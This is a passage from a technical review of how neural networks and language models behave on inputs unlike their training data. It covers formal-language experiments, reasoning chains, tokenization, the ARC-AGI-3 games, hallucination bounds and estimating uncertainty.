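The training sets ranged from 85 to 15,000 strings of up to 256 symbols. The LSTM is an older design that reads one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. Mamba, a state-space model, is a newer design with a similar memory. A transformer can access every earlier token. The table gives the average share of completions that followed the remaining rule. "Chance" means choosing every symbol with equal probability.

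| Rule to keep | Rule the prompt breaks | Chance | LSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of a's | Starts with b | 50% | 86% | 59% | 45% |
| Even number of a's | b's before a's | 50% | 100% | 96% | 7% |
| As many a's as b's | a's before b's | 15% | 38% | 30% | 66% |
| As many a's as b's and c's | a's, then b's, then c's | 0.3% | 7% | 10% | 19% |
| Square brackets nested | Round brackets nested | 13% | 54% | 64% | 98% |
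| Square brackets paired | Round brackets paired | 13% | 100% | 68% | 98% |

The transformer did best in three languages and nearly matched the LSTM in a fourth. It failed in the two that depend on parity, which has no C-RASP program. Even after legal prompts, it finished with an even number of a's only 39% of the time in the first of these and 16% in the second, so unfamiliar prompts explain little of the failure. In the first, its test loss was almost the same as the LSTM's (0.277 and 0.276), although the LSTM kept the rule after 93% of legal prompts. Larger transformers did no better.

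A newer version of the LSTM mostly scored between the LSTM and the transformer. The fifth architecture, a simple linear model, could not fit the languages.

These figures are optimistic because Mészáros and colleagues report the highest accuracy reached during training and count only completions that end. This may be why the transformer balanced its a's and b's 66% of the time here, compared with 43.7% in Reizinger and colleagues' experiment. The models also always chose the most probable token. When they sampled tokens from their next-token distributions instead, the LSTM seemed to do best overall. The table therefore ranks the models by their top choices, while extrapolation uncertainty involves comparing whole distributions.

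Mészáros and colleagues tracked the probabilities of all eight-letter strings during one training run on a language in which a's are followed by an equal number of b's. The transformer first favoured strings with the a's before the b's, whatever their numbers, and only later those with equal numbers. The researchers see this as a preference for the simpler rule. When a prompt broke the language's rules, the text that the transformer, LSTM and Mamba added still always had its a's before its b's, even when the numbers were wrong.

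### Falling back on a constant guess

A network could also respond to unfamiliar input with a default prediction. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as inputs become less like the training data, predictions often move towards the one that would give the lowest average training loss if the network ignored its input. For a classifier, this is the frequency of each class in the training labels. For a language model, it would be the frequency of each token in the corpus.

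Their explanation concerns the network's layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds constants called biases. After training, the weights respond mainly to a few directions in which familiar inputs lie. An unfamiliar input lies partly outside these directions, so the layer passes on a weaker signal, and later layers weaken it further. Eventually the biases mostly determine the output, and Kang and colleagues found that the biases alone produce something close to the best constant guess.

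For example, suppose 70% of the training labels are "yes". A bias of $\ln(0.7/0.3)\approx0.85$ gives "yes" a probability of 70% when the input provides no signal. The signal from a familiar "no" input might add −5 to this bias, which lowers the probability to 1.5%. If an unfamiliar "no" input loses 30% of its remaining signal at each of six layers, 12% of the signal is left. The signal then adds about −0.6, and the probability of "yes" is 56%.

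Kang and colleagues observed the trend on eight datasets with three loss functions. They measured how unfamiliar a set of inputs was by training a second model to distinguish it from the training data. They also found exceptions. Digit images that they had altered to make the network misclassify them produced a stronger signal than ordinary ones and pushed its predictions further from the constant guess. In a network that estimates age from photographs, blur moved predictions towards the constant guess, but speckled noise moved them away, towards higher ages. The researchers suspect that the network treated the rough texture as wrinkles.

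The only text experiment used DistilBERT, a small transformer, to classify Amazon reviews from new users. To make the shift larger, the researchers kept only reviews that the model had misclassified. Predictions on misclassified examples tend to be less certain, so this selection alone could produce some of the effect.

They did not test next-token prediction, where the results on rule-breaking prompts suggest that models do not usually fall back completely on token frequencies. A model that did would give the highest probability to the same token after every prompt. If it always wrote that token, it would either repeat one letter forever or stop immediately. The linear model did stop immediately in some of the languages, but the transformers often went on to balance their letters or brackets.

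Whether a model's default output is safe depends on its training objective. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class gives an average reward of $0.1\times1-0.9\times4=-3.5$. If a network trained to predict these rewards had to make the same predictions for every image, its best predictions would therefore favour abstaining. Such networks did abstain more often on unfamiliar images. Ordinary classifiers almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label in their training.

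### Cutting off extra digits

Some errors outside the training data follow a recognisable rule. In *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models to add numbers of up to ten digits, then gave some of them longer numbers. One fine-tuned model answered 83,186,863,480 + 3 with 8,318,686,351, which is the correct sum if the last digit of the first number is missing.

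The dropped digit still affected the model's answer, however. For 39,682,995,318 + 2, the model answered 3,968,299,534, which is 3,968,299,531 + 2 + 1. The extra 1 is the carry from adding the dropped 8 and 2.

The limit depended on the number of tokens rather than digits. Another fine-tuned model read up to three digits as one token, so numbers of ten, eleven and twelve digits all took four tokens. When one number had eleven digits and the other at most eight, this model got 90% of the sums right. Its accuracy fell to zero once a number needed a fifth token.

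Models that Zhou and colleagues trained from scratch hardly ever cut off digits like this. One answered 26,350,789,807 + 1 with 2,635,079,091, apparently adding the 1 in several places. Models trained from scratch and fine-tuned models can both add familiar numbers correctly, but they make different errors on longer ones. However, the evidence for cutting off digits comes from reading individual answers, and the researchers don't report how often it happened. The fine-tuned models had also seen the Pile, which surely contains eleven-digit numbers, so only additions with such numbers were new to them.

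Researchers already knew that longer inputs were a problem. In *Induced Natural Language Rationales and Interleaved Markup Tokens Enable Extrapolation* (2022), Bueno, Gemmell and colleagues trained T5, an early Google language model, on 100,000 addition problems. It always added numbers of up to five digits correctly but failed on those with more than six. They also fine-tuned three GPT-3 models to turn commands such as "jump twice" into lists of up to 22 actions. On commands requiring 24 to 48 actions, these models were right 6–14% of the time.

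Prompting a GPT-3 model with nine worked examples raised this to 95%. The examples explained each step and numbered the repeated actions, as in "JUMP 1 JUMP 2". The model scored 2.5% with explanations alone and 22.5% with numbering alone. The numbering probably helped because the model no longer had to keep track of how often it had repeated an action. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-3's training data, so these longer commands may not have been entirely new to the model. All these results are long out of date as a measure of what language models can do, but they show how much output format matters.

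### Chains of written steps

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained models from scratch to apply two operations to short strings of letters and write down the intermediate result. One rotates each letter by 13 places in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other shifts the letters one position to the left, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The models made no errors on pairs of operations seen in training but almost always failed on new pairs.

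| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Intermediate step correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except shift–shift | shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| All except rotate–rotate | rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| rotate–shift only | shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |

In the last row, the model carried out the two operations in the familiar order instead of the requested one. Its intermediate step was therefore wrong, but its answer was right because the operations give the same result in either order. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the written reasoning imitates patterns from the training data rather than following logic.

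If rotate–rotate is the only pair missing from this experiment's training data, every rotation in first place is followed by a shift. The rule "after rotating first, always shift" then fits the data as well as the rule "do what the second instruction says", and the models seem to have learned the first. This would also explain the 0.01%. If the strings had four letters, as in the researchers' length experiment, both rules give the same result for 26 of the 456,976 possible strings (ANAN, for example), or 0.006%, which rounds to 0.01%.

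The models quickly learned the missing pair when examples of it made up just 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. This would be expected if they could already perform both operations and only needed evidence against the wrong rule.

Changes in length and format also caused failures. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, and often added or dropped letters to get back to four. Models trained on a single number of steps failed on other numbers of steps. Inserting a meaningless token into the prompt hurt performance more than deleting or replacing a token. The results were similar for models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters.

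Goedecke's reply to an early version of the study, *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, objects that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to represent reasoning models. He also argues that applying fixed operations is computation rather than reasoning, because the model never has to choose between approaches or abandon one. He adds that people reason badly outside their field too. The current version partly answers the objection about size, because it includes larger models and finds similar trends after fine-tuning Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B. The second objection limits what the study can show about reasoning in general. The failure still matters, though, because a model that can't follow two instructions in a new order would also struggle with harder reasoning.

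Newer experiments with more varied data gave much better results. Liang and colleagues, who proved the bound for chains of familiar steps, also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to apply sequences of operations to six symbols. They used five operations, including reversing the string and removing duplicates. The table gives accuracies averaged over three random seeds, with 500 test problems of each length.

| Chains in training | 3 steps, written out | 9 steps, written out | 9 steps, answer only |
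|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 92% | 22% | 0.7% |
| 3 steps | 99% | 79% | 5% |
| 3 and 5 steps | 100% | 90% | 6% |

In another test, the training data included one operation only on its own, never in a multi-step chain. With written steps, the models still solved 67–87% of nine-step problems, depending on the operation. A model can therefore use an operation in a chain even if none of its training chains included it.

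Pretraining alone probably doesn't explain why these results are so much better than Zhao and colleagues', because they found the same failures after fine-tuning a larger Qwen3 model. The varied order of the five operations may matter more. Each one appears before and after several others in the training chains, which rules out shortcuts like "after rotating first, always shift". This explanation is untested, as the two studies also differ in their tasks and formats.

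The model made more errors per step on chains longer than those in its training data. After training on three-step chains, it solved 99.3% of three-step problems. At the same error rate per step, it would have solved 98% of nine-step problems, but it solved 79%. Even the early steps of a nine-step problem differ from those in the training data, because each written step includes the list of remaining operations, and this list is initially longer than any the model was trained on.

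*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) describes the evidence on reasoning problems longer than those in training as mixed, and two other experiments with written steps also had differing results. In *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025), transformers trained from scratch on graphs of up to 32 nodes could handle about 40 nodes, but their accuracy dropped rapidly on larger graphs. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a transformer generalised to problems of up to eleven steps after reinforcement learning on problems of at most four.

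### Combining facts without written steps

A model that has to answer immediately must combine what it knows within a single prediction. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 4,000 invented facts about 200 entities. From facts like "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", the model had to work out when Barack's wife was born. Training included all the facts, but the two-step questions used only 95% of them. Accuracy stayed near zero on questions that combined the remaining facts, although the model had seen each fact on its own.

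Earlier research had found that such transformers look up the first fact in their lower layers and the second in their upper layers. Venuto and Venuto suspected that facts seen only on their own were not available for the second lookup. So they also presented every fact with a placeholder token, which moved its relation to the position of the second relation in a two-step question. With this change, accuracy on the held-out combinations eventually reached 100% without any new two-step examples.

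Using the new format only for the held-out facts did not help. Apparently, the training data also had to use the format for facts that appeared in two-step questions. The model failed even on combinations of the other facts when training included no two-step questions. The experiment covers only two-step questions about artificial data, but it shows that the same architecture can either fail or succeed completely depending on how the training data present the same facts.

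Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025), in *Out-of-distribution generalisation is hard*, tested networks on new combinations of features, using images rather than next-token prediction. They trained the networks to move a coloured shape on a grid. Shape, colour and direction each had two values, and training covered four of the eight combinations. Three of the others differed from the nearest training combination in one value, and the last differed in two. A transformer with 4.6 million parameters produced the right image about 40% of the time when one value differed and never when two did.

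A network that Dimitriadis and Samothrakis designed to copy whole rows and columns got every image right even at distance 2, but it failed at that distance when the task was to rotate the shape. A suitable inductive bias can make a distant combination easy, but the designers had to know what kind of rule to expect.

### Which kinds of novelty were manageable?

Knowing that a new case is longer than the training examples, or recombines them, isn't enough to predict whether a model will succeed. Models often coped with nine-step chains after training on three-step chains, but not with eleven-digit numbers when each digit was a separate token. They coped better when the new case consisted of familiar pieces in familiar positions, as when eleven digits were grouped into four tokens, or when the placeholder put isolated facts where the second lookup needed them. Success was also more likely when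 the training data ruled out shortcuts. This pattern is easier to see afterwards than to predict, because developers usually don't know which pieces and positions a network relies on.

Random seeds sometimes mattered as much as the architecture. In the language whose strings start with b, the transformer kept the even-number rule 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 46 percentage points. A spread that large means that some runs almost always kept the rule or almost never did. For balancing a's and b's, the standard deviation was 16 points for the transformer but only 4 for Mamba. Mészáros and colleagues report using five seeds, but some of their other standard deviations are too large for five values between 0 and 100%, so the exact spreads are uncertain.

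Accuracy varied less across seeds in Liang and colleagues' main experiment. On nine-step problems, its standard deviation was 3 points after training on three-step chains and under 2 points after training on both three-step and five-step chains. Accuracy varied much more when the written steps left out the remaining operations. In one version of that test, accuracy on seven-step problems averaged 61%, with a standard deviation of 20 points.

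However, fine-tuning runs normally start from the same pretrained weights, and the seed changes only details such as the order of the examples. Close agreement between such runs doesn't show that separately pretrained models would agree. To estimate how much those models would disagree, researchers would have to repeat the pretraining with different seeds, which is affordable for the small models in this section but very expensive for a large one.

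## When do large language models stay reasonable on unfamiliar prompts?

Large models train on trillions of tokens of ordinary text, so they might handle unfamiliar prompts better than the small models in the last section. How well they handle them depends on whether the tokens, the task, the facts or the time period is unfamiliar.

### Familiar words in unfamiliar tokens

Splitting a text differently from the way the tokenizer does produces a token sequence that is absent from the training data. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues took the questions from 20 benchmarks, split them either at random or into one token per character, and gave them to three models fine-tuned to follow instructions. The table shows how much of its normal score each model kept on average.

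| Model | Random split | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These averages somewhat overstate how well the weaker models do, because guessing also earns points. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, OLMo's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 36.4% with one token per character. The lower score is 43% of the original, but random guessing among four answers would have given 29% of the original.

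Qwen's results are still remarkable given how unusual these prompts are. An English prompt of 100 tokens has roughly 400 characters, so splitting it into single characters puts it at least 300 edits from its usual tokenization. At that distance, the bound for models whose predictions change slowly is useless unless each edit changes the prediction by less than 0.002. Qwen's scores fell only gradually as the splits became finer.

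The same models did much worse before instruction tuning. Given text split into one token per character, the base versions of Llama and OLMo wrote nonsense, and at most 32% of their words were among the 10,000 most common in English. One answer to a request for a recipe began "I aam glade tio hear". Zheng and colleagues found that both kinds of model can interpret the text but treat it as misspelt. A base model continues in the same style, which is a sensible prediction if the text is misspelt. An instruction-tuned model has learned to answer fluently however the question is written. When the researchers varied the instruction training, separating question and answer into distinct turns mattered most.

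Language models sometimes did better with an unfamiliar split of the text into tokens than with the usual one. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849, 207, 991 and 3. Grouping them from the right, as people do with commas, raised the model's accuracy on ten-digit addition and subtraction from 36.5% to 70.2%.

Every token in these prompts was familiar. Some vocabularies also contain tokens that hardly ever occur in the training data, because developers may build the tokenizer from one body of text and train the model on another. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) presents methods for detecting these under-trained tokens automatically. The title refers to "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that is a single token in GPT-2's vocabulary. Rumbelow and Watkins reported in 2023 that an OpenAI model answered "distribute" when asked to repeat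 this name.

If a token never occurs in a prefix during training, the data don't determine how a model should handle it, as with the last token of "ac" in the three-token example. Substituting one such token can therefore leave a prediction undetermined, but models can still handle text with hundreds of edits if the edits only split familiar words into different tokens.

### Familiar tasks with changes

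Older models often became less accurate when a familiar task changed slightly. In 2022, Razeghi and colleagues gave arithmetic and similar problems to GPT models trained on the Pile. On some tasks, accuracy was over 70 percentage points higher for the tenth of problems whose terms were most common in the training data than for the tenth whose terms were rarest. In 2023, Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 was much less accurate at addition in base 9, where 5 plus 6 is written 12, than in base 10. The steps are the same except that one carries at nine, but base 9 is far rarer in ordinary text.

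*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) cites similar drops in scores when researchers slightly altered or reworded popular reasoning benchmarks. Such a drop can mean that the original questions were in the training data and inflated the original score.

Language models do better on some unfamiliar tasks when they write out their reasoning. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many D's are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 every time, though the correct answer is 1. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, so it can't count the letters directly. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spells out the word letter by letter and counts correctly. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, V3's failure came more from a poor method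 than from an unfamiliar prompt.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model with 13 billion parameters on English text from before 1931, so that programming in Python would be new to it. They gave the model, talkie, prompts that included a few example programs. It solved some problems, though far fewer than models trained on web text. All its correct programs were either single lines or small changes to an example. For instance, when given a function that shifts each letter five places forward, it changed a plus to a minus to write the function that shifts them back.

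Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. That is a generous reading, because the test counts a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts works, and a one-character change could be luck. But performance improved gradually as models of this kind got larger, which luck alone wouldn't explain.

### From under 1% to 100% on new games

The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests current models on tasks designed to be new. Each task is a small game on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The model isn't told the rules or the goal, and has to discover both by acting and observing what changes. The games contain no words or numbers, and the designers tried to avoid similarities with existing games. They included a game only if at least two of ten ordinary people completed it on first contact. The Foundation tests commercial models on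 55 unpublished games, which it deliberately made different from the 25 public ones.

If a person needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the model needs $a$, the level scores $(h/a)^2$, up to a cap, so a model that needs twice as many actions scores 25%. The test ends once the model has taken five times as many actions as a person, and later levels count for more. A model that finished only the first of five levels in every game, using five times as many actions as a person, would score $\tfrac{1}{15}\times\tfrac{1}{25}$, or 0.27%. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%, so the leading models were making almost no progress.

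Scores then rose quickly. The table combines the launch result, the results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the November results that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (launch) | 0.5% | not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

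In the standard setup for the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup adds two settings, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level in the standard setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the two settings. A model's performance on an unfamiliar problem therefore depends heavily on how much of its own earlier work is in the prefix. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

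This is strong evidence that current models can work out unfamiliar rules, and it contradicts *ARC-AGI-3*'s claim that even the latest reasoning models have limited ability in new domains. But it doesn't show that extrapolation uncertainty is low, because that uncertainty depends on the worst prefix, and a benchmark includes only prefixes its designers chose. Even if the 55 games were a random sample of all such games, a perfect record would be consistent with failure on up to 5.3% of new ones, at 95% confidence. Two models could also both score 100% while choosing different actions, so their next-token distributions could be very different.

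Mistakes are also unusually easy to correct in these games. ARC Prize notes that their rules are deterministic and their goals closed-ended, unlike much of the real world. A player who guesses wrongly about a rule usually finds out within a few moves, but most prompts provide no such correction.

Preparation for particular games can also raise scores without helping elsewhere. The Foundation tested Opus 4.6 with a harness (software that guides how a model plays) that researchers had built around three public games. The harness raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one other game, but the score stayed at 0% on another. Systems prepared for the benchmark have since improved. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of this year's ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56% with software that runs offline.

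### Facts that follow no pattern

A stranger's birthday can't be worked out by reasoning. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. Such plausible falsehoods are called hallucinations. For facts that follow no pattern, there is a minimum rate at which a certain kind of model must hallucinate.

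The limit relies on an estimate that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 statements of people's birthdays. Of these, 800 are about celebrities who each appear several times, and 200 are about people who appear only once. How likely is the next statement from the same source to be about somebody new? Remove one of the 1,000 statements at random. The person it describes is missing from the other 999 exactly when it was one of the 200, which has a probability of 20%. The Good–Turing estimate is therefore

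$$\frac{\text{number of items seen exactly once}}{\text{total number of observations}}=\frac{200}{1000}=20\%.$$

If birthday questions from the source come in the same proportions, about 20% of them will be about people the model has no data on. A guess is right one time in 365, so a model that always gives a date will be wrong on about 19.9% of all questions, even if it remembers every birthday in its training data.

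Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, first proved a limit of this kind, without prompts or the option of abstaining. The newer theorem includes both. With $N$ training examples, of which a share $\mathrm{sr}$ are facts seen once, the error rate for birthdays is, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;\mathrm{sr}-\frac{2}{364}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta.$$

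The third term allows for an unlucky sample. For $N=1{,}000$ it is about 2.4, so the theorem guarantees nothing in the example above, although the 20% estimate is still reasonable. With 100 million examples and the same share of facts seen once, the term shrinks to 0.015 and the limit is 18%, minus $\delta$.

Abstaining affects the last term in the theorem, $\delta$, which measures miscalibration. Call an answer confident if the model gives it a probability above 1/364. Then $\delta$ is the difference between the share of confident answers among the model's own answers and the share among the source's. The next table compares three models that always get the celebrities' birthdays right but differ on the unknown 20%. In this comparison, the source always gives a date.

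| Response for unknown people | Error rate | $\delta$ | $\mathrm{sr}-\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each date with probability 1/365 | 19.9% | 0 | 20% |
| One invented date, with certainty | 19.9% | about 20% | about 0 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 20% | 0 |

The first model is calibrated, and its error rate is almost exactly the share of facts seen once. The third model makes no errors, which the theorem allows because the model's $\delta$ is large. Hallucination is therefore avoidable, but pretraining discourages the solution because a model that always answers "I don't know" gives the true date a probability of zero, which makes its training loss infinite.

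Later training could reward abstaining, but many tests don't. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", so even a guess with one chance in 365 of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one gains one, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% confident.

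The theorem assumes that each answer is random, unrelated to all the others, and can be written in only one way. Birthdays nearly fit these assumptions, but many facts don't. A surname is some evidence of nationality, for example, so a model can guess nationality better than chance for people it has no data on. The theorem also assumes that users ask about the same people as the training data, in the same proportions. If they ask about obscure people more often, the error rate will be higher. *Innovation* (2026) adds that the 2023 bound becomes vacuous for a large enough corpus without a further assumption about the probabilities of unseen facts.

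Questions about the dates of people who don't appear in the training data are close to the worst case for extrapolation uncertainty. Any assignment of dates to these people fits the training data equally well, so two models can each assign high probability to a different date. A preference for simple explanations doesn't help, because the true dates have no simple explanation.

### Events after the training data end

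Many later events are also arbitrary facts relative to what was known in 1930. Levine and colleagues measured how unpredictable nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to talkie, using its loss in bits per byte of text. The loss rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The levelling off makes sense because even a description of a moon landing is mostly ordinary English.

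Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on text from before 1913. On 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, it and other historical models showed a similar rise in surprise around their own cut-off dates, while Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on modern text, showed none. However, more surprise at later years doesn't prove a cut-off, because *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of classical Chinese, found the same rise in models of older text that had no cut-off at 1840. One of them had even been trained on a collection containing the test text.

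Luo and colleagues got a clearer result by describing each event and asking the models what it was and when it happened. The instruction-tuned version of talkie gave the right year and correct further details for 34.5% of events before its cut-off and 0.0% of those after it. The best version of TypewriterLM did so for 6.2% and 0.1%. The results don't separate admissions of ignorance from invented answers, which would be the most useful thing to know about prompts beyond the training data.

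Both language and events change over time. To separate the two, Luo and colleagues used HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. They first removed questions that required knowledge from after 1800, which hardly changed the scores. Then they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite questions in older prose, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth".

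| Model | Modern wording | Older wording |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Talkie (before 1931) | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| TypewriterLM (before 1913) | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-1900 (before 1900) | 32.3% | 36.0% |

The modern models got worse, two of the historical models got better, and talkie's change was too small to be significant. The rewritten set has 2,048 questions and the filtered set has 5,362, so they may differ in difficulty, but that alone would probably move all the scores in the same direction. Unfamiliar style seems to have lowered the modern models' scores by 7 to 12 points on questions about cooking and family life.

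*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents Polish models trained on text from before 1918, cites a 2021 finding that models do worse on text from after their training period and that making them larger doesn't fix this by itself. Current chatbots can avoid predicting recent events from old data by searching the web or reading a document in the prompt.

### When the answer can be worked out

Distance from the training data explains these results poorly. A question split into one token per character is hundreds of edits from ordinary text, but the letters still spell the same words. A question about a stranger's birthday may differ from a training sentence by only a name, but nothing in the prompt or the data helps to answer it. Predictions are more likely to be reasonable if the answer follows from the prompt and patterns in the training data, or if the model can test its guesses, as in the games.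 The model must also have learned to use that information. The base models, for example, could read the oddly split questions but failed to answer them.

Commercial models' successes are hard to interpret because their training data are undisclosed, and a correct answer may come from a similar problem in the data. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on the earlier ARC puzzles, the prompt contained grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours, yet the model's reasoning used the colours that ARC assigns to those numbers. *ARC-AGI-3* cites this as strong evidence that ARC data were well represented in the model's training. The new private games reduce this problem, but developers have known the format since March and could have generated millions of similar games. Failures are easier to interpret, because if a model fails on a prompt that resembles its training data more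 than outsiders realise, it probably extrapolates even worse than it appears to.

Even researchers who choose every document can't fully control what a model learns. Talkie names Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and can give some details about the United Nations. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to volumes in long-running series. The catalogue had dated these volumes by the year each series began.

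## Can the uncertainty be estimated for one model and one prompt?

Measuring how far the training data determine a model's answer to one prompt requires finding the two models in the class that fit the data and disagree most about what comes next. No computer can search all the weight settings of a large model for that pair, but researchers can train several models on the same data and take the largest total variation distance between their predictions. This distance is only a lower bound, because other models that fit the data may disagree more.

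The estimate can be much too low. Of the 270 bracket classifiers that Li and colleagues trained, 28 rejected at least 90% of the wrongly ordered strings. A random sample of five of the 270 would have a 58% chance of including none of those 28. Retraining can therefore show that the uncertainty is high, but not that it is low. Even a high estimate needs some care, because part of the disagreement may arise from separately trained models never fitting the data in exactly the same way.

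Because of the cost of retraining, researchers mostly use cheaper scores, which measure something other than extrapolation uncertainty.

### Splitting the entropy of an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of models trained on the same data, usually from different random seeds. Bayesian methods have a similar aim, but average over many weight settings that are plausible given the data. Write $p_1,\dots,p_M$ for the predictions of the $M$ models and $\bar p$ for their average. The entropy $H$ of the average, which measures how spread out it is, splits into two parts:

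$$H(\bar p)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M H(p_m)+\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M \mathrm{KL}(p_m\,\|\,\bar p).$$

The first part is the models' average entropy, which researchers use to estimate aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the disagreement among the models, which they use to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

Three models answering a yes/no question might all give "yes" a probability of 50%, or they might give it 5%, 50% and 95%.

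| | 50%, 50%, 50% | 5%, 50%, 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 50% | 50% |
| Total entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average entropy | 1 bit | 0.524 bits |
| Disagreement | 0 bits | 0.476 bits |
| Largest total variation distance | 0 | 0.9 |

A prediction of 5% or 95% has an entropy of 0.286 bits, so the average entropy in the second case is $(0.286+1+0.286)/3=0.524$ bits. Someone who saw only the average prediction couldn't tell the two cases apart.

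The disagreement term is an average over models, while extrapolation uncertainty depends on the two models that differ most. If 99 models give "yes" a probability of 95% and one gives it 5%, the disagreement is only 0.037 bits, but the largest total variation distance is 0.9.

This split has critics, and *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that splits the variance. For the predictions of 5%, 50% and 95%, the total variance of the answer is 0.25, of which 0.135 comes from differences between the models and 0.115 from the randomness within each.

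The bigger obstacle for language models is the amount of computation required. *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2026) leaves out ensembles because their computation grows in proportion to the number of models. Ahdritz and colleagues say Bayesian neural networks require a prohibitive amount of computation. They also say that epinets, which need less computation and attach a small extra network to a trained model, have mostly been tried on models of up to 100 million parameters.

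Grünefeld and colleagues avoid training more models by asking how much a prediction would change if the weights changed slightly. If each weight $\theta_i$ varies independently with a small variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the predicted probability $p$ is approximately

$$\sigma^2\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial p}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2.$$

They drop $\sigma^2$, which is the same for every prompt, so the score needs only one model and one gradient calculation. But the score treats all small changes to the weights as equally plausible, including those that would spoil the fit to the training data. It also ignores models that training would reach from other starting weights. For a yes/no answer, the score contains the factor $p^2(1-p)^2$, which is 0.0625 at $p=0.5$ but only about 0.0001 at $p=0.99$, so a confidently wrong model tends to get a low score.

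They combined this score with two measures of aleatoric uncertainty and tracked all three through the written reasoning of five small models. On school mathematics problems, the combination predicted whether the final answer was right with an AUROC of up to 0.807. On logic puzzles, a logistic regression scored between 0.52 and 0.80, depending on the model. On its own, the gradient score did slightly worse than either aleatoric measure, so it probably isn't the main reason for these results.

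### Predicting two answers at once

The networks in an ensemble can agree on a bad prediction even for familiar kinds of input. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, trained eight networks to predict what share of human annotators would give each label to an image. The squared error estimated from the variance between the networks was 0.014, but the actual error was 0.053. When the researchers made the task harder by scrambling part of each image and adding classes, the actual error rose to 0.148 while the estimate stayed at 0.014.

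Their alternative is to train a model on two independent answers to each question. Suppose a model gives "heads" a probability of 50% for some coin. The coin may be fair, or it may land heads either 90% or 10% of the time, with the model unable to tell which. Training on one toss per coin can't distinguish these cases. But if the model is also given the result of one toss before predicting another of the same coin, its prediction stays at 50% for the fair coin and rises to 82% after "heads" for the biased one. Johnson and colleagues call this use of the first answer cheating, since it helps only if the model hasn't already learned the distribution.

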